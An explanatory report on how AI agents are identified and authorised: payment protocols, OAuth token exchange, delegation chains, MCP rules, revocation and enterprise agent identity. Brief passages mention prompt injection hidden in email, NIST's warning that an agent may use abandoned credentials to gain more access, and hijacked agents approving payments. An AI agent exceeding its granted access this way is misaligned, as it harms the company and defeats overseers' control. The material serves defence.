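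Under **Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol**, the agent vendor signs the agent's requests to a shop. OpenAI similarly signs requests from its cloud browser, but Visa makes the public keys available. The signature is tied to that shop, expires quickly and shows whether the agent is there to browse or pay. It doesn't show what the user wanted, but Goodwin describes separate Visa rules that partly cover this gap. They require a company that offers payments by agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records.

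**OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol** was designed for purchases inside ChatGPT. The shop sends the cart and total, and the user confirms the purchase in the chat. A payment company then issues a token that only this shop can charge, up to a set amount and for a limited time. OpenAI signs its requests to the shop, but the user does not sign anything with her own key. The evidence of her consent is OpenAI's record that she confirmed the purchase.

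| Protocol | What is signed | Who signs | Dispute it could help settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | The exact items and price | The shop and the user | Whether she approved the $600 lamp |
| AP2, user away | Limits set in advance | The user | Whether the agent exceeded her $60 limit |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's request to the shop | The agent vendor | Whether an approved agent or an impostor contacted the shop |
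| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Messages between ChatGPT and the shop | OpenAI for its requests | Whether the shop charged more than the token allowed |

The intent mandate could affect the lamp dispute most. If the shop receives a signed limit of $60 and still accepts $600, it has reason to know of the mistake, and the user has a much better case for cancelling. The limit would also be strong evidence against the vendor. But a signed mandate for "a good lamp" would settle very little, because the instruction is too vague.

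An agent can also produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after its user's authority has changed, as Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority*. They also describe how two simultaneous requests can each pass a spending check against the same balance and together exceed the limit. They propose that a system reserve the money before it approves a payment, and that each human approval cover one exact transaction. They work for a company that sells such a system, but the problems they describe are real.

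None of these protocols changes Regulation E or determines who must pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* describes AP2 as introducing a kind of payer that existing identity, fraud and Regulation E frameworks were not built for. Goodwin adds that a customer can still sue a platform that follows a card network's rules. The protocols also depend on shops and vendors using them. An agent that fills in an ordinary checkout page with the user's saved card leaves no signed record of her limit. Google named more than 60 partner organisations when it announced AP2, but there appear to be no reliable public figures for how many purchases people make through any of the three protocols.

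## How can a login system record that an agent is acting, and not its user?

A login system can issue an access token that names both the user and the agent, so a service's records show who asked for an action and which software carried it out. The standard format for these tokens dates from 2020, but it leaves many decisions to whoever runs the login system. Engineers are still drafting rules for agents that hand work to other agents. The tokens help only with services that accept them. On a website with only a login page, the agent still appears to be the user.

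### An ordinary OAuth grant

Suppose the office worker wants an AI assistant to order printer paper through her company's internal purchasing system, which staff use to order from approved suppliers. The OAuth steps are the same as in the refund example. She logs in with the company's login system and approves the assistant on a consent screen. Her browser then carries a one-time code back to the assistant, which exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its order.

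OAuth also stops a thief who has only the code from using it. The link that first sends her to the login system contains the assistant's identifier, the permission it wants (here `orders:create`) and a scrambled version of a random secret that the assistant has just generated. To collect the token, the assistant has to send the original secret along with the code. The login system scrambles that secret and issues the token only if the result matches the version from the link.

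The token identifies the worker and usually also the "client", the product that requested it. This isn't enough to tell an agent from a person, because people use clients too. An email program is one example. If the worker writes and sends a message in it, the mail service can log her name and the program's. The log entry looks the same if an agent built into the program writes and sends the message.

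### Putting the agent's name in the token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a way to record that an agent is acting for a user. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 8693 in 2020. It lets software exchange one token for another at a login system. An agent's request can include a "subject token", which represents the user, and an "actor token", which proves the agent's own identity. The login system checks both tokens and can issue a new one that names the user and the agent.

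If the request contains no actor token, the new token can name only the user, which is impersonation. Even when the agent supplies an actor token, the login system's policy determines whether the new token names the agent. A user's token can also contain a `may_act` field, which names a party allowed to act for the user, and the login system can refuse requests from anyone else.

Below are the contents of an invented token for the paper order. In use, it would be a long string of characters with the login system's digital signature, so an agent that changed the $200 to $2,000 would invalidate it.

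```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hartley.example",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.hartley.example",
  "sub": "maria@hartley.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" },
  "client_id": "office-assistant",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase",
    "supplier": "alder-paper",
    "max_per_order": "200.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }],
  "iat": 1796115600,
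  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer: the login system that signed the token |
| `aud` | The audience: the only service that should accept it |
| `sub` | The subject: the user on whose behalf the agent acts |
| `act` | The actor: the agent that is acting |
| `client_id` | The product that requested the token |
| `scope` | The general permission, here to create orders |
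| `authorization_details` | The limits on this grant: one supplier and $200 per order |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, here 9:00 and 10:00 (UTC) on 1 December 2026 |

The `authorization_details` field comes from a separate OAuth extension of 2023, and many services understand only the plain scope.

The name in `act` is only as reliable as the credential behind it. If several agents share a key, the name can't reliably show which of them acted. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is an IETF draft written by employees of companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. It would give each agent exactly one identifier, tied to a cryptographic key, and credentials that expire quickly. It calls permanent API keys an "antipattern", partly because such a key conveys no identity and works for anyone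 who copies it.

They would also keep every credential away from the language model. The software around the model would store the token and attach it to requests, as a browser does with cookies. An attacker who hides instructions in an email (prompt injection) then couldn't get the model to reveal the token, because the model never receives it, but might still get the model to request a harmful order.

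### What the agent may do with the token

An agent's effective permission should be the overlap, or intersection, of three sets:

**effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what this grant allows**

Suppose the worker may order up to $1,000 at a time from any approved supplier. The company lets the purchasing agent order up to $500 at a time, and only from Alder, Birch and Cedar. This grant covers orders of up to $200 from Alder. The agent can therefore order only from Alder, the one supplier included in all three permissions, and only up to $200 at a time, the lowest of the three limits.

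| Proposed order | May the worker? | May the agent? | Does the grant allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 from Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| $180 from Birch | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| $180 from Alder, after the company suspends the agent | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| $180 from Alder, after the worker moves to a job without purchasing rights | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

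The token is identical in all four rows, so to refuse the last two orders, the purchasing system has to look up the current rights of the worker and the agent when each order arrives. The RFC does not require this, because Jones and colleagues left such policies to each organisation. A system that checked only `sub` would let the agent spend up to $1,000.

A per-order limit also doesn't stop the agent from placing ten orders of $200. The grant could also set a total, but the token doesn't change as the agent spends, so the purchasing system would have to track how much the agent has spent.

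The rule is harder to apply when an agent serves a team. The `sub` field identifies only one user, and South notes in the OpenID Foundation paper that no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions. He recommends matching an agent's access to the permissions of the people who will see its output. In a shared chat channel, that would limit the agent to what every member may see. This is safe, but one junior member's limited permissions could make the agent much less useful to everyone else.

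### When one agent hands work to another

The purchasing agent now gives the price comparison to a second agent. The easiest way to do this is to pass on its own token. The purchasing system will accept the token from the second agent because an ordinary access token is a "bearer" token, which works for anyone who presents it.

But the price agent can then order paper, even though it only needs to read prices. The purchasing system also records the price agent's requests under the name `purchasing-agent-7`. If the price agent causes a problem, investigators will examine the purchasing agent instead, and the company can't cancel the price agent's access without cancelling the purchasing agent's too.

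Token exchange avoids these problems. The price agent sends the login system the purchasing agent's token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token, and asks only for permission to read prices. The new token would include these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria@hartley.example",
  "scope": "prices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "price-agent-2",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" }
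  }
}
```

The outer name is the agent acting now, and the inner name is the agent that called it. Under the RFC, the service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the outer name, and treat the inner name as information only. This lets an agent get data it isn't allowed to see by calling another agent. Suppose the company lets the price agent see Birch's negotiated prices but bars the purchasing agent from seeing them. The price agent can fetch the prices and pass them to the purchasing agent, and the service is not supposed to refuse because of the inner name. The login system therefore has to apply both agents' limits when it issues the new token.

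Each handover should narrow the permissions, a principle called scope attenuation. Within one company, a system can easily establish that reading prices is narrower than placing orders. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a computer often can't check whether another company's "catalogue" permission is narrower or wider. The other company also has to decide whether to trust the login system that issued the first token.

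A 2026 survey by the same group found no production-ready standard for tracing a chain of agents back to the person who started it. One draft submitted to the IETF notes that token exchange does not define how to preserve and validate that chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they reveal and whether others can verify it or must rely on what the agents declare.

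Another approach uses tokens called Macaroons and Biscuits, to which the holder can add restrictions without contacting the login system. The purchasing agent could add "prices only" to its token and pass it to the price agent, which could not remove the restriction. This is faster than token exchange, but South warns that the problem of cancelling such tokens after agents have passed them on is largely unsolved.

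### Asking the user about a particular agent

Token exchange normally takes place between servers, and the RFC doesn't explain how a user agrees to a particular agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes adding this consent to the ordinary grant. When the assistant sends the worker to the login system, it includes the identifier of the agent that would act for her. The consent screen shows her the product, the agent and the permissions. The login system ties the one-time code to her, the product and that agent. To exchange the code for a token, the assistant must also supply the agent's own credential, and the login system checks that this is the agent she approved.

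The draft says a login system "MAY" display a consent screen and that the screen "SHOULD" identify the agent, so a login system could comply without showing the screen or identifying the agent. Leaving these out might suit a company whose administrators decide which agents staff may use, but it would remove the proposal's main benefit for consumers.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign the grant herself. The design has ordinary identity tokens for the user, an identity token for the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and carries the user's signature. A service would no longer have to rely on the login system for evidence that she had consented. Payment mandates give shops similar evidence. However, ordinary users would need signing keys and would have to keep them safe.

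The agent's identity token could also list what the agent can't do. In one example, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and includes a video assessment, which the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

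Microsoft already sells a comparable product, Entra Agent ID. According to WorkOS, a company that makes login software, it adds fields to a token that identify the caller as an agent. It works well among Microsoft's own products, but other vendors don't use the format, and servers still exchange tokens without a consent screen for the particular agent.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a connector's server to accept only tokens issued specifically for it, and forbids the server to pass those tokens to other services. The agent's software must name the intended server both when it asks for authorization and when it collects the token.

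If the worker's agent reaches the purchasing system through such a connector, the connector must obtain a separate token for that system, for example by token exchange. Without this rule, a malicious connector could take the agent's token and try it on every other service the company uses. The protection depends on the login system, and according to the specification, some login systems can't yet tie a token to one server.

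Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (November 2025) made authorization optional. Its rules covered connections over the web, while a connector running on the user's computer was supposed to take its credentials from that computer. So a programmer's agent may still be using the programmer's stored keys, with no token that identifies the agent.

### Permissions that are broader than the task

Each service defines its own scopes, and few define one as narrow as "order paper from Alder". Google's permission to send Gmail messages, for instance, does not restrict who receives them.

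Combining permissions makes this worse. If a token request lists several scopes and several services, Jones and colleagues treat it as a request for every scope at every service. An agent that should read prices at Birch and place orders at Alder would need two tokens, because one token covering both scopes and both suppliers would also let it order from Birch.

General-purpose software often can't predict which permissions a task will need. Under MCP, it should request the scopes listed in the server's initial refusal or, if none are listed, every scope the server advertises. A user who wants to place one order may therefore see a consent screen that lists everything the connector can do.

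Otsuka and colleagues criticise MCP because, by default, an agent that has connected to a server can use all of the server's tools without a further check on each one. But MCP also lets an operator set up the server to grant only a few permissions at first, reject an operation that needs more, and send the software back to the user for the missing permission.

South, Marro and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a list of folders the agent may read. Ordinary software can reliably enforce the list of folders, but it can't determine whether an action is part of drafting a report. They suggest that a language model translate the user's instruction into rules about resources, which the user then corrects and approves. The rules would still hold if an attacker later tricked the agent. But even a perfect rule limiting the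 agent to Alder and $200 would let it buy $200 worth of envelopes.

### Consent that is weeks old

The worker approves the agent on 1 December. If the login system also issues a refresh token, the agent can obtain new one-hour tokens in January without asking her again. Those new tokens still rely on her December approval, although the company may already have plenty of paper by then.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an agent ask for approval when it needs it. The agent's server contacts the login system directly, and the system sends a prompt to the worker's phone. The prompt can include a short message, such as "Order paper from Alder, $240". The agent can continue with other work while she decides, and it receives a token if she approves. It can check for her answer at intervals, wait for a notice that she has decided, or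 have the token delivered directly.

Agents can produce more requests than a person can read. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which could lead to hundreds of changes in seconds. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA cannot keep up with autonomous agents. That is true if a person has to approve every action, but South proposes using CIBA only for unusual or risky ones. A company could let the agent place orders up to $200 and send only larger ones to the worker's phone for approval. If the threshold were $5, she would probably get so many requests that she would start approving them without reading.

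The message on her phone doesn't necessarily limit what the resulting token allows. If the token permits orders without capping the amount, the agent could obtain approval for $240 and then spend $420. The Authority Protocol, by Blackburn and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by tying each approval to one exact transaction. The system computes a digital fingerprint from the payer, recipient, amount, fees and other details. Once the person approves the transaction, the agent's software receives a credential that works only once. Any change to the details produces a different fingerprint and invalidates the approval.

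A separate session credential lets the agent gather information and propose payments, but the agent can't use it to make them. The agent can pay without human involvement within limits the company has set. If the recipient is new or the amount is larger, a person must approve the exact transaction with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The drawback of this strictness is that the agent would also have to ask again after a small change in the delivery fee.

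### Access that ends late

The token in the example is valid from 9:00 to 10:00. If the worker disconnects the agent at 9:05, the agent may still be able to place orders for another 55 minutes. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, which they can do without contacting the login system, so they don't detect the disconnection.

Exchanged tokens can last even longer. If the price agent got a one-hour token at 9:04, that token would last until 10:04. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the purchasing agent's token doesn't automatically cancel the price agent's. A login system can be built to cancel both, but it must then keep a record of every token it has derived from another.

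A service could check a token with the login system every time it receives one. This nearly eliminates the delay, but it slows down each request and makes the service depend on the login system being available. Shorter token lifetimes are simpler. A five-minute lifetime would limit the delay to five minutes, although the agent would need a new token 12 times an hour. Kasselman and colleagues favour short-lived credentials partly because they reduce the need for a separate cancellation procedure.

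Another approach, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, has the login system notify services when it withdraws access, but both sides have to support it. Since agents work quickly, South also suggests limiting how many times a credential works. If the worker's agent had a token for at most three orders of $200 each, it could spend no more than $600, however late the cancellation arrived.

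### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Token exchange and the `act` field (Jones and colleagues) | Published on the IETF's standards track in 2020 |
| Delegation token signed by the user (South and colleagues) | Research proposal from January 2025 |
| OpenID Foundation paper (South) | White paper from October 2025 that recommends existing standards and lists open problems |
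| Consent for a named agent (Senarath and Dissanayaka) | Individual IETF draft, expired in February 2026 |
| Agent identifiers and keys (Kasselman and colleagues) | Adopted by an IETF working group, which continues it under a new title |
| Model Context Protocol authorization | In use; revised on 28 July 2026 |
| CIBA | Finished OpenID Foundation standard |
| Authority Protocol (Blackburn and colleagues) | One company's design |

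Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless renewed. Adoption by a working group is a better sign of support because the group has agreed to develop the text, though the result may differ greatly from the original.

Several individuals submitted competing drafts in 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the `act` field in different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with rules for chains of agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) adds no new fields and ties each token to a key that its holder must have, so a token passed on without its key is useless.

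MCP's rules build on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth that was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

### Signing requests to an outside website

The paper supplier's public website doesn't accept tokens from the company's login system. An agent that visits the site through a browser can still identify its vendor by signing its requests, as OpenAI's cloud browser does. A proposal at the IETF called Web Bot Auth would make this common practice. South reports that the web-security company Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel were working on it with Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents.

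For each request, the vendor's software uses a private key to sign details such as the website's name and the time. The website checks the signature against the vendor's public key, so it can recognise the vendor whatever network address the request comes from.

Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing the part of a web address after the site's name does not protect the name. If the signature didn't cover the name, a dishonest site could copy a signed request and send it to another site, where the signature would still be valid. Short expiry times and single-use numbers make this attack harder.

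A vendor has several reasons not to sign. A signature makes its agent easy to block, and it gives a website good evidence of what the agent did there, which could be used in a lawsuit.

If an agent runs in the user's own browser, the vendor also has to decide where to keep its private key. If it put the key on every user's computer, someone would probably extract it and use it to pose as the vendor. If it kept the key on its own servers, those servers would have to sign every request. That might weaken the argument that won Perplexity its appeal, which was that the user's computer, not the vendor's servers, communicates with the shop. The vendor could give each device a separate key, but websites might then use the keys to track users across sites.

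Signing becomes more attractive if websites start to block all unidentified software. South expects this could create a two-tier web, in which known agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Large vendors would cope more easily than a programmer who has written an agent for personal use.

### Services that only recognise the user

The supplier learns from a signed request only that OpenAI's browser placed an order from the worker's account, not which limits she set. If the agent runs in her own browser and doesn't sign its requests, South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish its actions from hers.

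Older business systems that accept only an API key have a similar limitation. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them, a server that reads the agent's token, checks the permissions, and replaces the token with the API key. The company's gateway can log both the worker and the agent, but the system behind it receives the same key each time. If that system belongs to a supplier, the supplier would have to ask the company which agent placed an order.

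## How do companies manage agents' identities, including those nobody approved?

A company can manage an agent much as it manages an employee. It gives the agent an account, makes a named person responsible for it, limits what it can access and closes the account when the work ends. Microsoft and others sell systems for this, but the systems are new, and one industry survey found that only about a fifth of organisations keep a current list of their agents. The systems also depend on someone registering the agent. An employee can connect an agent in a minute without telling anybody, and no single setting prevents this.

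### The life of a non-human identity

Companies had service accounts and API keys long before they had agents, and a well-run company takes each account or key through the same steps. Suppose a sales analyst wants an agent that reads the customer database every night and emails managers a list of orders likely to arrive late. He files a request explaining what the agent is for and which data it needs. His manager approves it, and the company records an owner, who answers questions about the agent and decides when to retire it. An administrator creates an account that can read orders and send internal email, then stores the account's key in a vault, a protected system that releases the key only to the right program.

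The company replaces the key every few months, a practice called rotation, so that a leaked copy eventually stops working. At regular reviews, the owner checks that the agent is still useful and has no more access than it needs. When the managers no longer want the list, an administrator cancels the key and deletes the account.

Staff accounts go through similar steps, but these are largely automated because the personnel department records when people join and leave. Many companies pass those dates on through SCIM, a standard that lets a central login system create and delete accounts in other applications. South recommends SCIM and single sign-on for managing agents too. Agents have no leaving date, so somebody still has to record in the system that an agent's work is over.

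The keys are also easier to misuse than staff logins. A program running unattended can't answer a prompt on a phone, so it has no second factor, and anyone with the key can get in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US government's standards agency, notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Copies also make replacing a key risky. If nobody knows which programs use it, the change might stop the payroll, so administrators put it off.

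Companies often lose track of who owns a key. A contractor may have created it for a team that later merged with another, and the only record may be an account name such as "test2".

Agents add a problem that a backup script doesn't have, because an agent's instructions, tools and underlying model can all change while its account stays the same, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. A review in January is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will behave in March if the vendor has updated the model in between. A careful company would review the agent after each such change as well as on fixed dates. Agents also make forgotten keys more dangerous. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may find abandoned credentials and use them to get more.

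### When the analyst leaves

Suppose the analyst had skipped the request and built the agent himself in an afternoon. He would have created a service account in the customer database, pasted its key into a settings file, and scheduled the agent to run on a company server.

The analyst leaves on 30 June. That evening the login system disables his account, SCIM removes him from the connected applications, and a colleague collects his laptop. The agent still starts at 2 a.m. as usual. Its key belongs to the service account, which is still active, and neither the server nor the database checks whether the analyst still works there. The managers keep receiving their list, so they have no reason to ask who runs the agent.

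In September the company adds customers' bank details to the order records. The service account can read the whole record, so the agent starts sending the bank details to the model vendor along with everything else. In November a database administrator notices the nightly traffic, but the one person who could explain it has left the company. The administrator can disable the account and wait to see who complains, a common IT practice called the "scream test". Meanwhile, if the analyst kept a copy of the settings file and the database accepts outside connections, he can still read the customer records from home.

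The outcome depends heavily on which credential the agent had:

| The agent's credential | What usually happens when the staff account closes |
|---|---|
| The employee's session cookie | It stops working if the company's login system can end the session; otherwise it lasts until it expires |
| A token the employee approved through OAuth | The agent can't renew it, unless the service keeps its own accounts outside the company's login system |
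| An API key under the employee's own account | Some services cancel it with the account and others leave it active |
| A service account's key | It keeps working |
| The agent's own registered identity | It keeps working, but the company can see that the agent has lost its owner |

As the last row indicates, registering the agent wouldn't have stopped it on 30 June. That may be right, because the managers wanted the list. But registration would have let the company appoint a new owner in July, who might have asked in September whether the agent needed bank details.

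### Should the agent have its own identity?

The analyst could also have let the agent use his own login. *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, a blog post by the AI software vendor DataRobot, compares that arrangement with giving the agent a separate identity. An agent on a borrowed login inherits all of the person's access, and replacing the credential locks the person out too. Like DataRobot, most security guidance favors a separate identity, though each of its advantages depends on how the company sets it up.

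If an agent uses an analyst's login, the audit trail can't show whether the analyst, the agent or a thief read 40,000 orders at 2 a.m. NIST considers this especially serious in finance and health care, where an organisation may need to prove who took an action in a way that person can't later deny. A separate account identifies the agent's actions in the log. But if ten managers can instruct the agent, the log may not show which of them did, unless the service accepts tokens that name both the agent and the user. A clear log entry also doesn't prove that the agent behaved properly. Government guidance covered by Enterprise Security Tech describes hijacked agents that approve payments or change contracts while their log entries look legitimate.

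A separate identity also lets a company apply least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the access its task requires. The analyst may be able to see contracts and his team's salaries, and an agent using his login could see them too, although it needs only the orders. In practice, however, companies often give a shared agent whatever access any of its users might need, so a junior employee could learn something from it that her own login wouldn't show her. If the agent used her login instead, it would have no more access than she does.

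Companies also divide sensitive tasks between people, so that whoever requests a payment can't approve it. Suppose a clerk and her supervisor each connect the same agent to the payment system with their own logins. The agent can request a payment as the clerk and approve it as the supervisor, and the system will record two different people, as the rule requires. If the agent had its own identity, the system could detect that the same agent was making both the request and the approval, and block the payment.

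A separate identity can create the opposite problem. A finance agent that has its own right to approve payments might approve one for a clerk who doesn't have that right. To prevent this, the payment system must check the clerk's rights as well as the agent's. Using one agent to request payments and another to approve them also gives less protection than it seems to if both run on the same model, because a forged invoice that gets past one will probably get past the other.

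### Microsoft Entra Agent ID and its rivals

Entra is Microsoft's login system for companies, and its Agent ID feature gives agents accounts called agent identities. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has an identifier that is unique within the company but no credential of its own. The credential is stored on a "blueprint", a template from which a company can create many agents. The software uses that credential to request a token for one particular agent.

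Microsoft requires every agent identity and every blueprint to have at least one sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent. Owners manage the technical settings and are optional. This division is sensible because the person who knows why an agent exists often can't change how it logs in. In the example, the analyst would probably have been the owner and his manager the sponsor, so someone would still have been in charge after the analyst left.

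A new agent starts with limited permissions, some of which it inherits from its blueprint. According to Microsoft, it can get more through an "access package", a bundle of permissions that the agent, its owner or its sponsor can request. Inheritance saves work but can undermine least privilege, because permissions on a blueprint apply to every agent created from it. If a company lets a blueprint read all customer records because one agent needs them, the blueprint's other agents can read them too. Someone who stole the blueprint's credential could also request tokens for any of those agents. A company can reduce both risks by using separate blueprints for agents with different jobs.

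Microsoft has also added lifecycle policies. According to Entra Diff, an independent site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, these can require someone to reconfirm an agent periodically and can set a minimum number of sponsors. The site also describes a setting that lets any user in the company create blueprints. When it is off, only people with certain administrative roles can. Letting everyone create blueprints probably brings more agents into the register, including some that nobody has examined.

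The audit trail is still incomplete. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, which software uses to reach Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services, have no separate category for agents. Microsoft says they list an agent identity as an application. Some agents also have user accounts, which the logs list as users. An investigator has to match these entries with Entra's sign-in logs to identify the ones that came from agents. Entra also can't govern a key that another company's database issued, like the one in the analyst's settings file.

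Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a directory of agent identity products, listed 16 in November 2026. One of them, Aembit, began in October to cover personal agents that act for employees. It gives each agent an identity tied to the employee, with short-lived credentials that the company can cancel without affecting the employee's own login. It also keeps the credentials for other systems away from the agent. BeyondTrust's product looks for agents and connectors on employees' computers. It tries to tell an agent's actions from its user's, and it can block a risky command or hold it until a person approves. BeyondTrust's approach is more useful against agents that nobody has registered.

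Okta, another large maker of login systems, announced its own agent features at its 2026 conference. Thiemann's *Oktane '26 brings clarity to AI agent identity security* links the announcement to companies' worries about agents. In Cross App Access, an earlier Okta project, an administrator instead of the employee decides in advance which applications may connect to each other. The login system enforces that decision, so employees don't see a consent screen. Both applications have to support the method.

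### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader argument for such controls in a post on X on 10 October 2026, summarised in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). Nadella wrote that engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concluded that a company should assume any advanced model it uses could be compromised, whatever the model's maker has promised.

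Nadella compared models to powerful insiders, such as an administrator who can open every file. He reasoned that any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even without bad intentions. Companies already manage such people by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges, logging what they do and containing the damage they could cause. Nadella wants the same controls for models, kept outside the model so that one that goes wrong can't switch them off. He also asked for tamper-proof records that people can read, audits that don't depend on the model under review, and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorized person stop a model mid-task.

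The comparison supports giving agents separate identities, because a company can't limit or log an insider it can't tell apart from other people. But some of what keeps human insiders honest doesn't apply to agents. An agent has no salary to lose, and a company may run a thousand copies of it, all with the same flaw, while an employee can be in only one place. Companies therefore have to rely more on technical limits. Stopping an agent in an emergency also takes more than disabling its account, since tokens it already holds may work until they expire, and a company can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. Nadella's company, Microsoft, sells the identity system that his argument favours, though the argument applies equally to its competitors' products.

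SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) reports similar advice from a conference held by SailPoint, another identity company. Speakers recommended a human owner for each agent, controls outside the agent, and "just-in-time" access, which a company grants for a task and withdraws afterwards. If the analyst's agent had received access for only ten minutes each night, a stolen copy of its credential would have been useless outside those ten minutes.

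### What NIST has produced

NIST has so far published advice and questions about agent identity, but no tested design that a company could copy. The work began in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The paper asked companies what the project should cover. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing for a session on the results.

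The August blog post draws on those comments. It warns against sharing credentials with agents, using keys that last for years, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too much on human approval. The post recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates them. It also argues that standards such as OAuth already cover many business uses. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop has little control over its customers' agents.

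On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which apply to tokens in general, not only to those of agents. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

The project is still at the planning stage. In mid-November, the NCCoE's official project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and a new online hub for resources. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses where the February paper had "AI".) The centre was still collecting views on the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration. Companies choosing an identity system in 2026 therefore have to rely mostly on vendors' own designs.

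### Connections that nobody approved

An employee can bring in an agent without requesting approval, assigning it an owner or registering it. She may click "allow" on an OAuth screen, install a browser that contains an agent, or give a desktop agent a key from work. The company needs different settings to block each of these.

Companies have the most control over the OAuth screen. In Entra, an administrator can forbid employees to approve outside software, or let them approve only software from verified publishers that asks for low-risk permissions. Employees can ask an administrator to approve software they can't approve themselves. Changing the setting doesn't cancel permissions that employees have already granted, so someone has to review those separately. Google Workspace has a similar control that lets an administrator trust, limit or block each outside application. Neither system controls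 accounts that employees hold directly with a supplier or other outside service.

Consent settings don't stop an agent that runs in the browser, because it never triggers a consent screen. To stop it, a company needs control of the computer. Administrators can limit which programs run on company laptops and allow only approved browser extensions. If the approved browser has a built-in agent, they also need to switch that agent off, since a ban on new software won't affect it.

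The employee might then use her home laptop. A company can prevent this by accepting logins only from devices it manages, which also blocks a browser running on an agent vendor's servers. Passkeys, which are login keys stored on the user's device or in a password manager, also help against remote browsers because she can't type one into a vendor's form as she could a password. An office network filter does less than either measure, because she can start the remote browser from her phone.

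Keys are the hardest to control. GitHub lets an organisation require approval for certain access tokens and limit how long they last, and Google Cloud lets a company prevent staff from creating new keys for service accounts. These settings reduce the number of new long-lived keys but don't remove the ones already on a programmer's machine. Blocking unapproved desktop agents helps, but an approved agent may also read the files that hold those keys. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox.

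NIST notes that a connector can ask the user for more information during a task, which could include a password. The Model Context Protocol warns developers not to use this feature for sensitive information, but a dishonest or careless developer might do so anyway, and no setting stops an employee from answering.

Strict settings can also push people towards worse methods. If an administrator takes three weeks to approve a calendar connector, an impatient employee may export the calendar and upload it to a personal account that the company can't see. NIST argues that credential sharing will keep spreading among consumers unless the secure way is also the easy way. That seems just as true of employees.

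### How common is this?

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. Entro Security, CyberArk, Strata and Astrix all sell or have sold identity-security products, and Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, carried out the surveys that Strata and Astrix paid for, and Microsoft commissioned its own. Otsuka and colleagues cite two of the figures below, which appear to come originally from Entro and Gravitee.

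| Finding | Sample | Date | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 non-human identities for each human one | 27 million non-human identities | 2025 | Entro |
| 82 machine identities for each human one | 2,600 security decision-makers | 2025 | CyberArk |
| 20% of organisations have a formal process for cancelling API keys | 818 IT and security professionals | 2024 | Astrix |
| 21% keep a real-time inventory of their agents | 285 IT and security professionals | Late 2025 | Strata |
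| 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right | More than 900 executives and technical staff | Published in early 2026 | Gravitee |
| 14.4% had full security or IT approval for every agent they launched | The same | The same | Gravitee |
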